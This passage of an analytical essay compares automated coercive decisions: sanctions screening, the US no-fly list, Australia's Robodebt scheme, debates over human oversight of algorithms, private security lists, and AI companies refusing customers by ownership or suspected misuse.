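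Even where the high-risk duties apply, they have not started yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

The classification matters to customers because Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Clyde & Co point out that this right can help where Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, but only if the decision relies on a high-risk system. A customer stopped by a bank's screening model will therefore usually have to rely on the GDPR and, from July 2027, the anti-money-laundering regulation.

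## How far the lessons apply to other coercive decisions by AI

Sanctions screening is easier to automate than most kinds of coercion. Officials have already chosen the targets, so the software only has to judge whether two records describe the same person. That question has a correct answer, and a passport can often settle it. A bank can also usually return money it held by mistake. An agency that uses software to decide who claimed too much in benefits, or which traveller looks dangerous, lacks most of these advantages.

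Screening shares other features with many coercive decisions. Few of the people checked are targets, so most alerts are wrong. An institution usually suffers more for missing a target than for stopping the wrong person. Private firms often carry out the refusal, and the person refused may never learn why.

| Decision | Who chooses the targets | What the software has to judge | What a correction restores |
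|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions screening | Government, in public | Whether two records describe one person | The money, but not a lost sale |
| US no-fly list | Government, in secret | Whether two records describe one person | Future flights |
| Australia's Robodebt | The system itself | Whether someone owes the state money | The money, but not years of distress |
| AI company refusing by ownership | The company | Who controls the customer | Access |
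| AI company refusing for suspected misuse | The company | What the customer is trying to do | Access |

### The no-fly list and its redress number

The American terrorist watchlist causes the same name-matching errors as the SDN List, but travellers can complain to a public office. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist*, an August 2025 review by the audit office of the US Congress, describes the system. People on the watchlist's No Fly List may not board any flight to, from or over the United States, and people on other parts face extra searches. The government normally refuses to confirm or deny that anyone is on the watchlist.

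A traveller who keeps getting stopped can apply to the Department of Homeland Security's redress programme. If officials find that they have confused him with someone else, they add him to a Cleared List. They may also give him a seven-digit number to enter whenever he books a flight.

Bank customers have no such number. Mr Rashad can prove to one bank that he is not the listed Mr Rashid and still set off the same alert at the next. OFAC could issue a number to people who had proved their identity, and banks could check it alongside the name. The banks would still have to confirm that the number belonged to the customer, since a listed person might steal one.

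American citizens, nationals and permanent residents sent the programme about 20,000 inquiries between December 2021 and September 2023. Only 289 concerned the watchlist. Many of the other applicants had been selected at random, but travellers have no way to know this because the system is secret.

Of the 289, only 21 were cases of mistaken identity. The other 268 people really were on the watchlist. Officials removed 88 of them and moved nine to a less restrictive part, so more than a third got some relief. This suggests that perfect name matching would leave many of the system's errors in place. It does not show that a third of the watchlist is wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to apply and some listings were justified when officials made them.

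The figures also leave out nearly everyone on the watchlist. Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* puts the total at more than one million people, about 6,000 of them Americans. Americans can ask for the reasons after an airline refuses to board them, and nine did so in the period GAO studied. By the end of that period, officials had taken one of them off the No Fly List and had not resolved the other eight cases. According to *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Terrorist Watchlist Report* (2025), a press release from the federal watchdog PCLOB, people struggle to contest a listing because they cannot see the classified information behind it.

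Even a court victory may not undo the effects of a mistaken listing. The FBI put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian architecture student at Stanford, on the No Fly List through human error. She won her case in January 2014, after more than eight years, as *The Politics of Security Lists* (de Goede and Sullivan, 2016) recounts. She still could not return to the United States, because the State Department had copied the mistaken entry into its own visa database and only the department could delete it. The same problem can arise when banks buy their lists from data companies.

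The pressure to stop too many people also exists without fines. In 2009 the father of Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian man, warned an American embassy about him. Officials put his name in a classified database but thought the information too thin for the No Fly List. On Christmas Day he tried to blow up an airliner bound for the United States. Afterwards the number of American citizens on the list apparently almost doubled.

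### Robodebt had no list to check

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, looked for welfare overpayments. The system averaged a person's yearly income and compared the result with the benefits paid each fortnight, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half. She reports her income correctly throughout. Her earnings for the year are A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system counts that average as her income for the fortnights when she claimed benefits, and bills her for money she was entitled to.

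The system had the right person and the right yearly income but used the wrong method to calculate what she owed, so a better matching threshold would not have helped. A bank reviewer can often identify a false match by checking a date of birth already on file, but to disprove a Robodebt bill, the woman would have needed payslips or bank statements for the fortnights in question, possibly from years earlier.

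By the end of 2016 the government had moved from a limited release to more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that the scheme stayed in place until 2019 despite numerous tribunal decisions rejecting income averaging. Each ruling cancelled one person's debt but did not change the method. TransUnion had similarly removed disputed alerts one at a time while continuing to match by name.

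In November 2019 the Australian government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income, and in 2020 it settled a class action and reduced the affected debts to zero, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The commission's final report, in July 2023, found that the scheme had produced inaccurate results and broken the income rules in the Social Security Act (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report*, 2024). It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in a statement by Prime Minister Albanese, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

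Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted by IDM, took the report's basic message to be that "there should have been a human in the loop". That would have helped only if the human could reject the averaging method, since an official who had to apply it would have sent the woman the same bill. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* describes a recommendation that addresses the fault more directly. The commission wanted a body to monitor automated decisions across government, which could have checked whether the method was lawful before the notices went out.

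### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

Legal scholars and computer scientists disagree about whether requiring a human reviewer protects people or merely makes a bad system look acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, others require that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

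Green argues that an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. Most of the studies Green reviews found that people follow wrong advice, reject good advice, and often trust a wrong answer more when it comes with an explanation. Requiring human review still reassures lawmakers and the public, so an agency can introduce a tool it could not have defended without a promised reviewer, and can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

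In Detroit, for example, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial-recognition system misidentified him. The police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed a bad investigation. He had admitted the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

That error rate alone is not a reason to reject the system, since most sanctions screening has an even higher one. A high rate is tolerable if the next step is a quick check of a birth date, but dangerous if it is an arrest. Green's broader objection, that police should not use this technology at all, is harder to answer. He argues that a perfect reviewer would only make an unjust system easier to defend.

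Green also criticises *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a defendant's risk score from the COMPAS program so long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green observes that judges have no reason to use a score that cannot change the sentence, and that the court's safeguard has not worked if the score can change it.

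TransUnion's defence in the Ramirez case, that lenders were supposed to check its alerts, fits Green's account well. Bank screening fits less well, because OFAC and OFSI fine the bank rather than the junior employee who cleared the alert. The bank's managers cannot escape the penalty by blaming a reviewer, but they can still justify crude software by pointing out that reviewers check its alerts.

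Recent work supports parts of the argument. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a public register's entry for Avola, a program that advises caseworkers. The register states that a caseworker always has the final say, which the study calls "a comforting but shaky reassurance", since staff may defer to a program they believe simply applies the law. The study analyses how oversight could fail but does not measure how often Avola's users accept a wrong answer. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of an illusion of control when an organisation gives people responsibility for preventing harm but no real power to prevent it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise recommends that lawmakers avoid "scapegoating" people for failures outside their control.

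The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from child protection. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied hotline staff who used a risk score to decide which reports of maltreatment to pursue. Staff followed the recommendation less often when the displayed score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule the recommendation. Green treated this study as an exception.

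*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, among child welfare workers who decided which families to investigate. Access to an algorithm reduced both hospital admissions linked to maltreatment and the surveillance of Black children. The workers did not follow the algorithm mechanically, and the researchers calculated that full automation would have done worse.

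These workers may have had information that a level-1 reviewer often lacks. Someone who reads or hears a report about a child can learn things that a risk score leaves out, while a reviewer checking a stranger's payment may see only the name and address that the software has already compared. Human review probably adds most when the reviewer has information that was not available to the software, which for a bank means information about its own customers.

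Lobel (2024), however, argues in *Automation Rights* that lawmakers are too quick to require human involvement in fields where automation works well. If a model cleared alerts more accurately than people, making an employee approve each decision could add delay and mistakes.

Green would classify decisions by how much discretion they need and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Matching a name and birth date needs little discretion, so a program that had passed rigorous, open tests could do most of it. Calculating a Robodebt bill also needed little discretion, but the method was untrustworthy. Before an agency used an algorithm in an important decision, Green would require it to publish evidence that the algorithm works and that staff can oversee it, and to win approval through a public review.

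*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) similarly argues that lawmakers should regulate the whole system of people and machines. For a bank, both approaches suggest using planted alerts to test reviewers and software together, not just checking that a reviewer exists.

### When private firms add to the list

Scholars who study security lists doubt that the state simply chooses targets and firms carry out the choice. De Goede and Sullivan treat a list as a "device", a tool that shapes who counts as a threat instead of just recording it. They found that the American watchlist's definition of a "known terrorist" included people whom other sanctions lists named only on suspicion, so the doubt was no longer visible once a name had moved from one list to the next.

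De Goede and Sullivan's main private example is World-Check, a database that banks buy to check customers. It held 1.2 million records in 2009, and its representatives said that only 10 to 20 per cent of them came from official lists. Its researchers took the rest from court records, news reports and other public sources, and used their own judgement in borderline cases. The company still regarded a person whom the UN had removed from its terrorism list as a "heightened risk", and there was no formal way to contest an entry. De Goede and Sullivan borrow the philosopher Judith Butler's phrase "petty sovereigns" for private employees who make security decisions like these.

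They also think that lawsuits can strengthen a list by making it look fairer. After European courts demanded reasons for UN listings, the Security Council's committee began publishing short summaries, but it still listed people on secret intelligence. Their view seems too pessimistic about the results. By July 2014, 34 people and 27 organisations had left the list through the Ombudsperson, whose office also resulted from this legal pressure.

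Amicelle and Jacobsen (2016), in *The cross-colonization of finance and security through lists*, used fieldwork in Britain and India to argue that banks adapt security lists to their own work, which changes both the lists' purpose and who has power over their use. Amicelle, in *Financial crime and surveillance*, adds that financial institutions, which are not security companies, now do most of this surveillance.

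The risk of prejudice grows when the bank has to judge behaviour. University of Waterloo's *Bank customers' financial activities being heavily policed* reports on 30 interviews with Canadian officials and bank staff about suspicious-transaction reports. The indicators were vague, and the researchers concluded that employees' own ideas about gender, race and age influenced whom they reported. Thirty interviews cannot establish how often this happened, but a reviewer comparing two birth dates has much less room to apply such ideas than a colleague deciding whether a customer seems suspicious.

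Governments are also moving towards that harder question. The British Home Office is developing Cerberus, a machine-learning platform, with BAE. It aims to identify threats before they reach the border, according to *The Legal Infrastructures of UK Border Control* (2025). A traveller whom such a system wrongly flags has no list entry to disprove, so he would have to show that he is not dangerous, which he cannot do with a passport.

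### AI companies that refuse customers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does not sell to customers in certain countries, including China. In September 2025 it extended the ban to companies elsewhere that are controlled by owners in those countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that companies had been getting round the ban through foreign subsidiaries, and that governments such as China's can compel firms to share data or help intelligence agencies, wherever those firms operate.

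The test resembles OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, but its threshold is slightly higher. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) gives the threshold as more than 50 per cent, owned directly or indirectly, while OFAC's rule starts at exactly 50. Selat, the half-owned distributor in the earlier example, would meet OFAC's threshold but not Anthropic's, although Anthropic's wording also refers more broadly to "control".

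The ban cost Anthropic revenue that an executive put in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the ban. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* notes the company's concern that such firms could train competing models on Claude's answers.

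A refusal under this policy is not delegated coercion in the sense used so far, unless a government also forbids the sale. The company writes the rule, applies it and bears the cost. This difference may matter little to the customer. A firm in Singapore that schedules dental appointments could lose access because an investor in Shenzhen owns 60 per cent of it, even if nobody suspects it of wrongdoing and its file contains no errors. The firm can challenge the ownership figure, but evidence of good conduct would not help it under the rule. The American remote-access rule of November 2026 uses a similar test for rented chips, so companies and governments may increasingly refuse the same firms.

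Banning a user for suspected misuse is a harder decision. A criminal looking for a weakness in a hospital's network may ask a model the same questions as a security consultant hired by the hospital, and the company running the model can't see the consultant's contract.

Attackers are also rare, so the same base-rate problem arises. If 100 of a company's million users are attackers, software that flags 95 per cent of them and 0.1 per cent of everyone else will flag 95 attackers and about 1,000 innocent users. A company that closed every flagged account without further checks would mostly ban innocent users.

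The consultant needs to know roughly which activity caused the ban, so that she can send the contract to someone who can restore her account. A very detailed explanation would also teach the criminal what to avoid. Companies can publish how many accounts they ban, how many users appeal and how many appeals succeed, but even complete figures would miss innocent users who gave up and went to a competitor.

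### Fewer mistakes, or more coercion

More capable AI could reduce both kinds of error. In the tests of AI reviewers described earlier, false matches fell sharply, though some models missed more true ones. Grimon and Mills provide stronger evidence that both errors can fall together, because they measured what happened to families in a working public service. A model could also explain a decision more cheaply than an official can. It might tell Mr Rashad that the listed man is 20 years older and ask for one document to settle it. But the explanation would have to reflect the actual reason for the decision, and one model in Huyut's test sometimes recorded findings that contradicted its verdict.

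Cheaper review could also lead governments to coerce more people. Suppose a government wants banks to refuse accounts to everyone with an unpaid fine, and the new list produces 10,000 false alerts a day. At £20 for each human review, checking them would cost £200,000 a day, and the banks would oppose the plan. If a model could do each review for 2p, checking them would cost £200 a day. Wrongful refusals could rise even if the checks became more accurate. If the rate of wrongful refusals per check fell by 90 per cent but governments ordered 20 times as many checks, the number of people wrongly refused would double.

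Robodebt is the clearest evidence for this fear, since automation let the government send notices on a scale that individual investigation could hardly have matched. The growth of the terrorist watchlist is weaker evidence, because most of it came before today's language models, so governments evidently expand lists without them. The list grew from 150,000 names in 2004 to about 1.8 million in November 2022, according to congressional committee figures reported by CBS News. (The oversight board's lower total may reflect a different way of counting.)

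Automation may also remove employees who would have objected. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people keep the skill to oversee a system by practising work that AI now does. A bank that let a model clear alerts for five years might have few people left who could recognise its mistakes. But Robodebt shows that having people in place is not enough, because the scheme went ahead in an organisation where, according to a passage quoted by IDM, "concerns are suppressed".

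Human discretion can help or harm the person being screened. One car dealer doubted the alert on Sandra Cortez and sold her a car, but another believed the alert on Sergio Ramirez and turned him away. Some people have also broken the rules deliberately. Abousfian Abdelrazik, a Canadian resident of Montreal, was stranded in Sudan after the United States had him put on the UN's terrorism list in 2006. De Goede and Sullivan report that more than 100 people, including former officials and professors, defied the sanctions by contributing to his air fare home. Software that reliably blocked every payment for a listed person's benefit would have stopped them, and it would also stop a sympathetic bank clerk from helping an arms dealer.
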